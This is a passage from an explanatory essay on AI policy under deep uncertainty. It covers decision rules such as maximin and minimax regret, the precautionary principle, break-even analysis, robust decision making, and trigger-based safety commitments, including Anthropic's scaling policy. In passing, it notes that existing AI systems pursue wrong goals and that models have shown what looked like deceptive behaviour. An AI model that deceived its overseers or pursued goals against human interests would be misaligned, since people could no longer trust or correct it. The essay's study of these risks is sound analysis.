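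Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out this rule in 1989. It gives the same answer as expected value when the set contains only one probability for each future, and the same answer as maximin when the set contains every possible combination of probabilities. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) applies the rule to AI policy and concludes that uncertainty makes the best policy more precautionary, with higher taxes, stricter caps and more reliance on standards for tracing where content came from. That conclusion depends on which effects are uncertain, because the rule penalises the option with less predictable results. The rule could favour leaving the technology alone if the effects of a tax were harder to foresee than those of the technology.

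### Are probabilities always available?

Savage later became the best-known defender of the opposite view, which decision theorists call Bayesian. Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, so anyone who can choose can also supply one. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In the deployment example, if the mixed future has a 10 per cent chance, a government that chooses fast over staged deployment is acting as though the severe future has a chance below about 14 per cent. A Bayesian would say the government should state its estimate and let others criticise it, since its decision implies one anyway.

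Sunstein replies that people's choices reveal what they believe, but those beliefs may have no basis. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, but nobody would base regulation on those probabilities. The philosopher Jon Elster similarly argued that a political scientist could give odds on whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that it would be foolish to act on them. Sunstein thinks real uncertainty arises when an event has no precedent, when the parts of a system interact unpredictably, or when too many factors affect the result. AI plausibly meets all three conditions.

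Inventing numbers can also do harm by hiding how little is known. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on strong, poorly supported assumptions. He blames incentives, because scientists reward strong findings and the public rewards simple recommendations. As a result, two analysts may publish precise, contradictory forecasts when each should have reported a wide range. Dominitz and Manski extend the criticism to Bayesian methods, which require a starting probability even when there is little credible basis for choosing one.

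Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, suggests that forecasts of AI catastrophe can have some basis if they are broken into steps that have partial precedents. Past progress in AI is evidence about whether developers will build a system that surpasses people in general ability. Existing systems that pursue the wrong goal are evidence about whether such a system would act against human interests, and the extinctions that humans and invasive species have caused are evidence about what would happen if it did. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives an overall estimate.

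This makes the reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't make the estimate precise. If each step could have a probability anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, the product could range from 0.8 to 51 per cent. If that were the chance of the severe future in the deployment example, fast deployment would be the better choice at the low end and staged deployment at the high end. Tokson also cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more, though the median in the survey Jones cites was lower for one wording of the question.

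The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty is rare and that regulators can often say a probability lies between, for instance, 1 and 5 per cent. If the range is narrow enough, they can use break-even analysis, which finds the value of an unknown quantity at which the preferred option changes. A Bayesian can likewise report how a decision varies across a range of beliefs. Probabilities used this way help show what a decision assumes, provided they are not treated as measurements.

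### The limits of maximin

Maximin appeals to people who worry about catastrophe because it guards against the worst case, however unlikely. The philosopher John Rawls defended the rule only for situations in which nobody can estimate the probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be realistic.

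Sunstein objects that such cases are too easy. Anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, but real protection usually costs far more, and following maximin regardless of cost could ruin a country. A country might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to prevent. After paying to prevent a few of them, it might have no money left to deal with a very bad but not catastrophic hazard that has a 90 per cent chance of happening.

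The rule can also sacrifice enormous benefits, which Sunstein calls "miracles". Preventing every worst case from AI would mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income. Precautions can also create uncertain risks of their own. The row of zeros in the deployment example is correct only if a halt is safe. Suppose other countries carried on, and a country that halted would lose 250 in the severe future because it had no defences. Maximin would then pick staged deployment over the halt, because staged deployment would have the least bad worst outcome.

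Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general but attractive under certain conditions. The later essay suggests that regulators can recognise those conditions by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Moving from fast to staged deployment improves the worst outcome by 160 and gives up 30 in the benign future, which looks like a good trade. Moving from staged deployment to a halt improves the worst outcome by only 40 and gives up 70.

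A Bayesian could object that this comparison still depends on probabilities. Leaving the mixed future aside, giving up 30 to save 160 is worthwhile only if the benign future is less than about five times as likely as the severe one. The objection is fair, but judging whether one future is five times as likely as another is much easier than giving exact odds for both.

Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. Tokson goes further and describes AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. Yet Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A strict application of maximin to the deployment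 example would lead to a halt, whereas the bill was much closer to staged deployment. The bill is easier to defend by Sunstein's test than by maximin, because it offered some protection at a moderate cost.

### Farber's proposals for regulators

American agencies analyse the costs and benefits of major rules under guidance from the White House budget office. Under the 2003 version, in force when Farber wrote, agencies that could not estimate probabilities were to present several scenarios and consider further research, but the guidance offered little help with building the scenarios or using them to reach a decision. Farber worries that a possible catastrophe then gets little weight in the analysis, because only quantified effects enter the totals.

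Farber proposes new guidance modelled on the rules for uncertainty in environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know. The guidance would name specific techniques and require agencies to explain which ones they used and why. One technique is to test policies against large numbers of scenarios. Farber finds another, α-maxmin, especially attractive. It extends Hurwicz's rule from single outcomes to whole models.

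Farber gives the example of a decision that would cause an expected $1 billion of harm according to one model and $10 billion according to another, when nobody knows which model is right. The official making the decision chooses a weight, α (alpha), for the worse result and gives the remaining weight to the better one. Leaving aside any extra aversion to risk, an α of 0.7 gives a weighted harm of $7.3 billion and an α of 0.3 gives $3.7 billion. The official can then compare the weighted harm with that of other options.

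To use the method, officials must decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them (α). Farber argues that politicians and the public can understand these choices, so that the people responsible for a value judgement can see it, where experts might otherwise have buried it in a model. However, no evidence can show which α is correct. Two officials with the same facts could choose different values of α and reach opposite decisions, and either could pick a value to suit a decision already made. Farber presents the available methods as tools for clarifying an analysis and does not expect any of them to identify the right answer.

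### The precautionary principle

Governments and campaigners more often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form, which holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out the argument that a government must do nothing until the science is certain, but leaves open what it should do.

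Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply a similar version of the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the possible risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content.

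In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists agreed on the Wingspread Statement, a strong form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. For AI, this could mean that developers must show a model is safe before releasing it. Bullock (2026) contrasts this approach with "permissionless innovation", under which governments would mostly just enforce existing laws, and argues for a course between the two.

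The main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, gives the example of a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water. Keeping the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year in the worst case. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending that much makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die earlier. One disputed estimate is that every $7 million spent leads to one death, which means the new limit could itself cause almost 30 deaths a year. Both options carry a possible risk to life, so the strong form forbids both. Sunstein makes the same argument about drug testing, since long trials protect patients from bad drugs but deprive them of good ones. The argument would apply equally to testing an AI system that detects cancer.

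Supporters of the principle also disagree about which option counts as cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate may save the lake, but scientists disagree about whether it would work and whether the lake would recover anyway. The lake's death scores −12, and the chemical's harm to land animals scores −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is therefore −17, if the lake dies regardless, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, and Hansson considers it the precautionary one. Under minimax regret, adding the chemical is better, because its largest regret is 5, against 7 for doing nothing.

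The best reply to the charge of paralysis is in the philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Steel first rejects some easier answers. Ignoring risks below a minimum standard of evidence, for example, does not help when a precaution's side effects also meet that standard. Steel also thinks Gardiner's restricted version of maximin avoids contradiction only because it is limited to easy cases.

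Steel relies instead on proportionality, which has two parts, according to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the same precaution it is used to justify. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions to more costly ones.

Suppose a government adopts the rule "restrict any AI system that could plausibly cause a catastrophe". It must then check whether the restriction itself could plausibly cause one. If a staged release would only delay some products and reduce some profits, the rule allows it. If a complete halt could plausibly hand a decisive military advantage to a hostile state, the rule excludes it, and the government must find a milder precaution or demand stronger evidence before acting. If a staged release and a halt would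 both prevent the harm, the efficient choice is the one that sacrifices less.

This answers the claim that the principle always forbids everything, though people can still disagree about which catastrophes are plausible. A more technical dispute continues over whether the principle is compatible with other reasonable conditions on choice. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that it is not, and critics replied that his argument assumed people can always compare likelihoods and values. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's argument to cases where they cannot.

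### What the rule leaves to judgement

A decision rule turns a completed table of payoffs into a decision, but it doesn't determine which futures belong in the table, and adding a single future can change the decision. Suppose the government adds a catastrophic future to the deployment example, with payoffs of −10,000 for fast deployment, −2,000 for staged deployment and 0 for a halt. The largest regret from staged deployment rises from 40 to 2,000, while the largest regret from a halt stays at 100, so minimax regret now picks the halt. If the government instead adds a miraculous future, with payoffs of 5,000 for fast deployment, 3,000 for staged deployment and 0 for a halt, minimax regret picks fast deployment. Dominitz and Manski warn against leaving out credible futures and against including so many that the chooser disregards what people do know, but decision theory has no test for which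 futures are credible.

The choice under minimax regret can also depend on an option that nobody following the rule would choose. Suppose we keep the original three futures and add a reckless option worth 300 in the benign future, 0 in the mixed one and −1,000 in the severe one. The best possible benign result is now 300, which raises the largest regret from staged deployment to 230, while the largest regret from fast deployment remains 200. The choice therefore switches from staged to fast deployment.

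Staged deployment does well under most of these rules partly because its invented payoffs are decent in two futures and tolerable in the third. A real staged release might be slow and still fail to contain the harm. It might also do better than it does in the table, which leaves out what the government would learn along the way. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator who first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a controlled setting, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax on the expected harm does not, because developers differ in their beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. The value of keeping the choice open (option value) depends on the regulator still being able to withdraw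 the system after the trial.

Manski concludes that when no option is best in every future, we can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. He would have society decide how to value the outcomes and researchers decide which states of the world are possible. These tasks are hard to separate. If researchers exclude the catastrophic future as too far-fetched, minimax regret favors staged deployment over a halt, so under that rule they have also chosen the government's policy.

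## How can one plan without an agreed forecast?

The couple planning the wedding lunch can decide whether to get a marquee without knowing the exact chance of rain. The marquee costs $400 and would save them $1,500 if it rained, so on average it is worth the money if the chance of rain is above 400 ÷ 1,500, or about 27 per cent. Two guests who put the chance at 40 and 80 per cent should therefore both favour getting it.

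Some decisions about AI may be similar. Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing how AI will affect jobs. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who studied how AI could affect American federal debt, think policies that work well in different scenarios would be "especially valuable".

The main reason to think people can appraise AI before its effects arrive is that an analyst needs to know only which assumptions would change the choice, not which future will come. People can then investigate or debate those assumptions and leave disputes about the others unsettled.

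### Break-even analysis

The couple's 27 per cent is a break-even value. We can find one for the deployment example by leaving out the mixed future and treating fast deployment's loss in the severe future as an unknown, H. Let p be the probability of the severe future. Staged deployment gives up 30 in the benign future (70 against 100) and saves H − 40 in the severe one. The options are equally good when 30 × (1 − p) = (H − 40) × p, so staged deployment is better when p is greater than 30 ÷ (H − 10).

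If H is 200, as in the original table, staged deployment is better when the chance of the severe future is above 16 per cent. That threshold falls to 3 per cent if H is 1,000 and to 0.3 per cent if H is 10,000. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent should choose staged over fast deployment if it thinks H is more than 610.

Advisers who agree that H is about 1,000 could therefore all recommend staged deployment, even if their estimates of the chance ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. They would prefer a halt only if they put the chance above 64 per cent.

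Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, calculated a break-even figure for a much larger choice, whether to allow autonomous AI agents. The study, from the American research institute RAND, simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. One restricts AI to tools that assist people, while the other allows autonomous agents that can do tasks at least as well as people and copy themselves. The simulated economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ended up about 3.6 times as large. To make up for the lost growth, a society that gave up agents would need other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on its attitude to risk.

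At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, giving up agents would break even if it lowered everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by roughly 1 to 2.4 percentage points. Sytsma's model assumes that developers have already solved the safety problems, so readers have to judge the size of the danger separately. Extreme runs also pull up the averages. The median gap in growth is 2.6 percentage points, but in some runs the economy with agents ends up several orders of magnitude larger than the one without them.

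Someone still has to decide whether the real probability lies above the threshold. If H is 1,000, an adviser who puts the chance at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent will recommend different options, and the government can't use the analysis to decide which of them to believe. But the advisers now know that, to agree on an option, they only need to settle whether the chance is above 3 per cent.

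A more serious limitation is that the calculation varies only one unknown. The 3 per cent threshold assumes that staging prevents 96 per cent of the damage from fast deployment, reducing the loss from 1,000 to 40. If staging prevented only 10 per cent, the threshold would be 23 per cent.

### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, planners vary many assumptions at once to test options against many possible futures. They look for an option that does acceptably in most of those futures and identify the ones in which it fails. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the method, mainly for problems such as water supply and climate change.

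Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, explains how robust decision making reverses the usual order of work. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people agree on assumptions and then rank the options. In robust decision making, they start with a proposed plan and test it under many assumptions before trying to agree on them. Lempert's reason is partly political. People who dislike a recommendation based on a forecast tend to attack the forecast, which may be harder to defend than the recommendation itself.

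The decision makers first set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to calculate how each plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each a complete set of assumptions. In a step called scenario discovery, they search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds. The decision makers consider whether they can change the plan to avoid those failures and what that would cost, and the analysts test the new version.

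Suppose fast deployment would lose 1,000 in the severe future, but people disagree about how likely that future is and how much of the loss staging would prevent. The table shows the expected value of staged deployment minus that of fast deployment.

| Chance of severe future | Staging prevents 10% of the loss | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −28.7 | −24.7 | −21.7 |
| 5% | −23.5 | −3.5 | 11.5 |
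| 20% | −4.0 | 76.0 | 136.0 |

Staged deployment is better in only three of the nine futures. It is better when the chance of the severe future, multiplied by the share of the loss that staging prevents, exceeds about 3 per cent. A government might therefore spend less effort estimating the odds and more improving the staging, for instance by keeping the system on servers from which the developer could withdraw it.

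#### The Port of Los Angeles

Lempert illustrates the method with a study that he, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller did for the Port of Los Angeles. The port upgrades each container terminal every few decades. Strengthening a terminal against an extra metre or so of sea level is fairly cheap during an upgrade and much more expensive at other times. The port had to decide whether to strengthen a terminal at the next upgrade in case the sea rose much faster than expected, although climate scientists could not reliably estimate the probability of this.

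The researchers took the building costs and discount rate as known, and fitted a probability distribution for ordinary sea-level rise to past trends. They treated five other inputs as deeply uncertain: the size and timing of an abrupt rise, the increase in storminess, how long the terminal would stay in use, and how much flood risk future managers would tolerate. They then tested 500 combinations of values for these inputs. Strengthening the terminal cost more than it saved in about two-thirds of the combinations, but in a few it saved up to 20 times its cost.

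Strengthening the terminal was worth the cost mainly when three conditions held together: the sea rose abruptly and soon (roughly two metres by 2100), storms became much worse, and the terminal stayed in use for more than 50 years. The managers' tolerance for flooding mattered less. The researchers then calculated the break-even point and found that strengthening might make sense if the chance of all three conditions occurring together was above 7 per cent.

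The researchers waited until this point to ask how likely that scenario was. Two expert assessments implied a 14 to 16 per cent chance of the abrupt rise, so the other two conditions would need a joint probability of nearly 50 per cent for strengthening to be worthwhile. The port had never kept a terminal in use for that long, and the evidence did not suggest that such a large increase in storminess was likely. Lempert concludes that the port could reasonably decide against strengthening this terminal, even at 1 per cent of the upgrade's cost. Strengthening might have been worthwhile at one of the three other port facilities that the researchers examined.

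The port's staff could discuss how extreme sea-level rise would damage their terminals before anyone asked them to accept that such a rise was likely. Lempert thinks this helped engage them in the analysis.

#### What remains of cost-benefit analysis

The Los Angeles study was still a cost-benefit analysis in some respects, because it measured outcomes in money and compared benefits with costs. Lempert proposes keeping those features but dropping the single probability distribution and the practice of having experts give officials a single ranking.

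The method can also work when people disagree about values. Analysts can vary the value they assign to a life between futures, just as they vary the rate of sea-level rise, or they can report each outcome separately. A study of the Colorado River used 26 separate measures, including water deliveries, recreation and cost, so that the federal government and seven states could see what each strategy would sacrifice.

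#### Applications to AI

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) used robust decision making to test 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity and how easily one task could replace another. Sytsma distinguishes vertical automation, which improves tasks that machines already do, from horizontal automation, which gives machines tasks that people do now. The best packages all strongly encouraged vertical automation, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality.

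The case for also encouraging horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Economists can measure both, so the study helps identify which evidence to collect. But it scores policies by income and inequality, so a package that is robust by those measures could still do badly if AI caused a serious accident.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the method for testing AI companies' safety policies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends it for governments deciding which emergency capabilities to build. It suggests prioritizing capabilities that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. Hospital backup systems would probably qualify, since they would help after a cyberattack by AI agents or human criminals,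 or after an ordinary power cut.

#### Who chooses the futures?

Critics of robust decision making can point out that the analyst still chooses the range of futures. In the Los Angeles study, storms raised the sea by at most about 1.6 metres, whereas Hurricanes Ike and Katrina produced surges of up to 7 or 8 metres on the Gulf Coast. Leaving such storms out may be reasonable for California, but it was a judgement that the analysts could not check using the 500 futures, because all of them excluded such storms.

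Planners can also bring probabilities back in without noticing. The researchers gave equal weight to the futures within each group when they calculated the 7 per cent threshold, so a different sample could have produced a different threshold. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether choosing a plan that does well enough in many futures seems sensible only because people implicitly assign those futures probabilities. They also ask why anyone should settle for "well enough" rather than seek the best option after allowing for uncertainty.

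Lempert answers the second question by arguing that people facing deep uncertainty may reasonably give up some performance in the expected future to be less exposed if their assumptions are wrong. As for the choice of futures, picking a range takes less knowledge than assigning a probability to each future in it. The range is also visible, so anyone who thinks it too narrow can add a future and run the model again. This is a good reply when someone can describe the missing future and the model can represent it. It doesn't help with a future nobody has imagined, but a single forecast wouldn't either.

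There is little evidence on whether the method leads to better decisions. In one experiment that Lempert cites, people preferred a display of results across the range of probabilities to a ranking based on a best estimate. In another study, some experts found the computer-generated scenarios harder to understand than those from a more traditional process. Neither finding shows that the method improves decisions. It also needs more computing and more complete models, and it suits planners with wide discretion better than agencies that must justify each decision under fixed rules. So there is not yet much support for the hope in Lempert (2025), *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, that such methods can repair relations between experts, officials and the public.

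### Plans with triggers

The most robust plan is often one that changes as people learn more. The wedding couple could agree on Monday to hire the marquee if Thursday's forecast gives more than a 27 per cent chance of rain. A forecast above that level is a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets off a planned action. The couple can disagree about the weather all week, provided they agree on the response and the firm still has a marquee on Thursday.

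*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to build such plans instead of treating any single forecast as a target. It suggests that people who expect slow progress should revise their plans if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* identifies three other disputes that evidence could settle: whether AI's uneven abilities are temporary, whether institutions will slow its use, and whether AI can automate innovation.

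Governments could write triggers into law. At a workshop described in Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, some groups proposed triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. If that is right, getting a trigger adopted may be harder than choosing its threshold.

#### If-then commitments by AI companies

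AI companies have used triggers in their safety policies, usually as if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes one for AI that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The company or a regulator names a "tripwire" capability in advance and requires additional protections for any model that reaches it. Developers of less capable models avoid the expense. The protections have to include security for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who obtains the weights could undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

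Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's policy paired levels of capability with increasingly strict safeguards. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

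Part of the plan worked. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including software that blocks content related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards and that their cost was reasonable. This is the company's own assessment, but the safeguards have stayed in place.

Anthropic found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had reached a trigger. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

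On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It kept the existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The new version adds a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

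Anthropic's original commitment was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They disliked the change at first, but came to think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

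According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic did introduce the third-level safeguards. But those were manageable, and the company withdrew a much more demanding promise before having to act on it.

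*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates the criticism with a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, calling for a pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done so, or come close, and companies have not paused. However, nobody made that commitment in 2020, and a critic choosing triggers today already knows which ones have been met. Still, the example suggests that people easily get used to events that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write the trigger down beforehand.

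#### Who decides that a trigger has gone off?

Company triggers create a conflict of interest, because the company that would pay for the response also judges whether its model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic acknowledged this problem. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

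Even an honest judge will make mistakes. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. The test will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and miss five dangerous models. Mengesha warns that false alarms destroy a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers allow harm to build up.

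Uncertainty about the threshold also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they do not know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate and understand what is at stake. Similarly, doubts about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold weakened the company's case for action by other companies and governments.

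Mengesha proposes moving part of the process from the companies to a public authority, which would keep a list of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met. The scenarios could cover dangers that company policies neglect, such as psychological harm to vulnerable users or criminals using AI agents on a large scale.

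Nobody has tried this registry, and its managers would still need tests that work. But it would address the conflict of interest, which Anthropic's experience suggests matters at least as much as the wording of the threshold. California, New York and the European Union have taken a smaller step and started requiring the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks. A published framework is easier to check, but Anthropic can still revise its own, and did so three more times between the February release and the end of May.

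### The argumentative approach

Break-even analysis, robust decision making and triggers all need a list of options and some idea of what counts as success. Sometimes people have neither. Suppose a company offers a city council AI software that ranks families on the waiting list for public housing. The councillors may disagree about whether need should count for more than time spent waiting. They may also disagree about whether the real problem is the ranking or the city's shortage of homes, and simulating more futures would not settle either question.

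Hansson, who devised the example of the dying lake, and fellow philosopher Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn proposed an argumentative approach for decisions like this, in which deliberation is itself the method. People examine the arguments about what the problem is, which options and values to consider and when to decide, instead of treating these questions as settled before the analysis begins. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) applies the approach to AI policy, especially the use of AI by public bodies.

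Nordström starts from Hansson's list of types of uncertainty. People can be unsure about the facts, what is possible, what others will do, their own values, what the decision consists of, or what the words mean. More information might resolve uncertainty about the facts, but it will not necessarily reduce the other kinds. In the housing example, a trial could show how often the software makes mistakes, but not how much a year of waiting should count against a sick child. Councillors who waited for the results before discussing that question would be no better prepared to answer it.

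Nordström sometimes overstates her case. She writes that more information will not reduce the uncertainty about AI policy, but later accepts that some of it might diminish with time. She is more convincing when she makes the narrower claim that officials who treat all uncertainty as uncertainty about facts may delay for no benefit.

The approach includes examining how people frame the decision. Calling a product an "AI solution", for example, implies that there is a problem and that the product will solve it. Regulating AI may seem absurd to someone who thinks of it as mathematics, but someone who thinks of particular uses can easily discuss banning face recognition for general surveillance. Nordström worries that technology companies have too much influence over the framing, and notes that industry supplied almost half the members of the European Union's expert group on AI.

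Officials can also plan around timing by postponing a decision, making a provisional one and revisiting it later, or dividing it into a series of smaller decisions. In 2021, for instance, the European Parliament invited the European Commission to consider a moratorium on facial recognition by public authorities in public spaces until the systems met standards on fundamental rights and bias. Nordström advises against relying on postponement alone, because much of the uncertainty would remain when the delay ended. She sees more promise in provisional decisions, and suggests that governments could set rules for their own use of AI before attempting a general AI policy.

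A sceptic might say that deliberation produces no answer, or favours whoever argues best. Nordström argues for the approach on theoretical grounds and gives no evidence that councils using it would decide better. But a cost-benefit analysis of the housing software would also depend on a view about need and waiting time, and without discussion, the software's designers would probably have chosen that view.

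Nordström also considers the objection that leaving a decision open weakens people's commitment to it. Housing staff who expect the council to change its mind next year have little reason to learn the new system, and families cannot plan around it. She proposes setting in advance the conditions for reopening the decision. The council could, for example, keep the software for three years unless families win more than one in ten of their appeals against its rankings.

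## How accurate have early judgements of new technologies been?

Planning for many possible futures takes less foresight than relying on one forecast, but people still have to judge which futures are plausible, what a rule would cost and which warnings deserve attention. Researchers have compared many past judgements of this kind with what later happened, and enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates for researchers to check those too.

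### Technology forecasts since the 1960s

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, according to Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). "Very likely" events should happen much more than half the time, so Kahn and Wiener were too confident. They did far better on computers and communication, where about 80 per cent of their forecasts came true. A plausible reason is that computers were already getting faster and cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so forecasters could extend the trend.

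*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts from government documents and other sources, and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered the near future. Carie Mullins, a co-author, had already studied old forecasts for the US Secretary of Defense's office. That study found that extending quantitative trends predicted timing better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

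Fye and colleagues found that events arrived earlier than predicted about as often as later, so a planner can't correct a typical forecast by adding a few years. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though the reason was not clear from the data.

Scoring forecasts also takes judgement. If a forecast said that home computers would be "common" by 1990, one scorer might count it as correct if a tenth of households owned one, while another might require half.

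### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Regulators often have to estimate what a rule will cost before they adopt it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The estimate of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

A regulator can overestimate the total cost of a rule because factories remove less pollution than expected or because each tonne costs less to remove. Suppose it expects them to remove 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant at $500 a tonne, for a total of $500,000. If they remove only 600 tonnes at that price, the cost is $300,000, but the public gets about 60 per cent of the expected benefit. If a new filter lets them remove all 1,000 tonnes at $300 each, the cost is again $300,000 and the public gets the full benefit.

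Harrington and colleagues found that overestimates of total cost often came from the first kind of error, so the regulators had probably overestimated the benefits too. Where the estimated cost per unit was too high, they point to unanticipated innovation, especially under rules that used economic incentives, which usually leave firms free to look for a cheaper method.

Later reviews have also mostly found more overestimates than underestimates, but this does not prove that regulators are biased. Suppose a rule has an 80 per cent chance of costing $50 million and a 20 per cent chance of costing $300 million. Its expected cost is 0.8 × $50 million + 0.2 × $300 million = $100 million. A regulator who published that figure for many such rules would be right on average but would overestimate the cost of about four in every five.

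Cost estimates in the energy sector are particularly uncertain, according to Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), which discusses how the US Environmental Protection Agency reappraised its rule on mercury. A rule's benefits are uncertain too, because some may arrive without it. If cheap gas closes a coal-fired power station, for example, its mercury emissions stop anyway. Legal Planet favours letting firms choose how to comply, and notes that some rules provide a way out if costs turn out much higher than expected.

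Both features would suit an AI rule whose cost nobody can estimate well. The dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act was partly about how many systems the law would cover, and regulators have often got quantities wrong.

### Ignored warnings and false alarms

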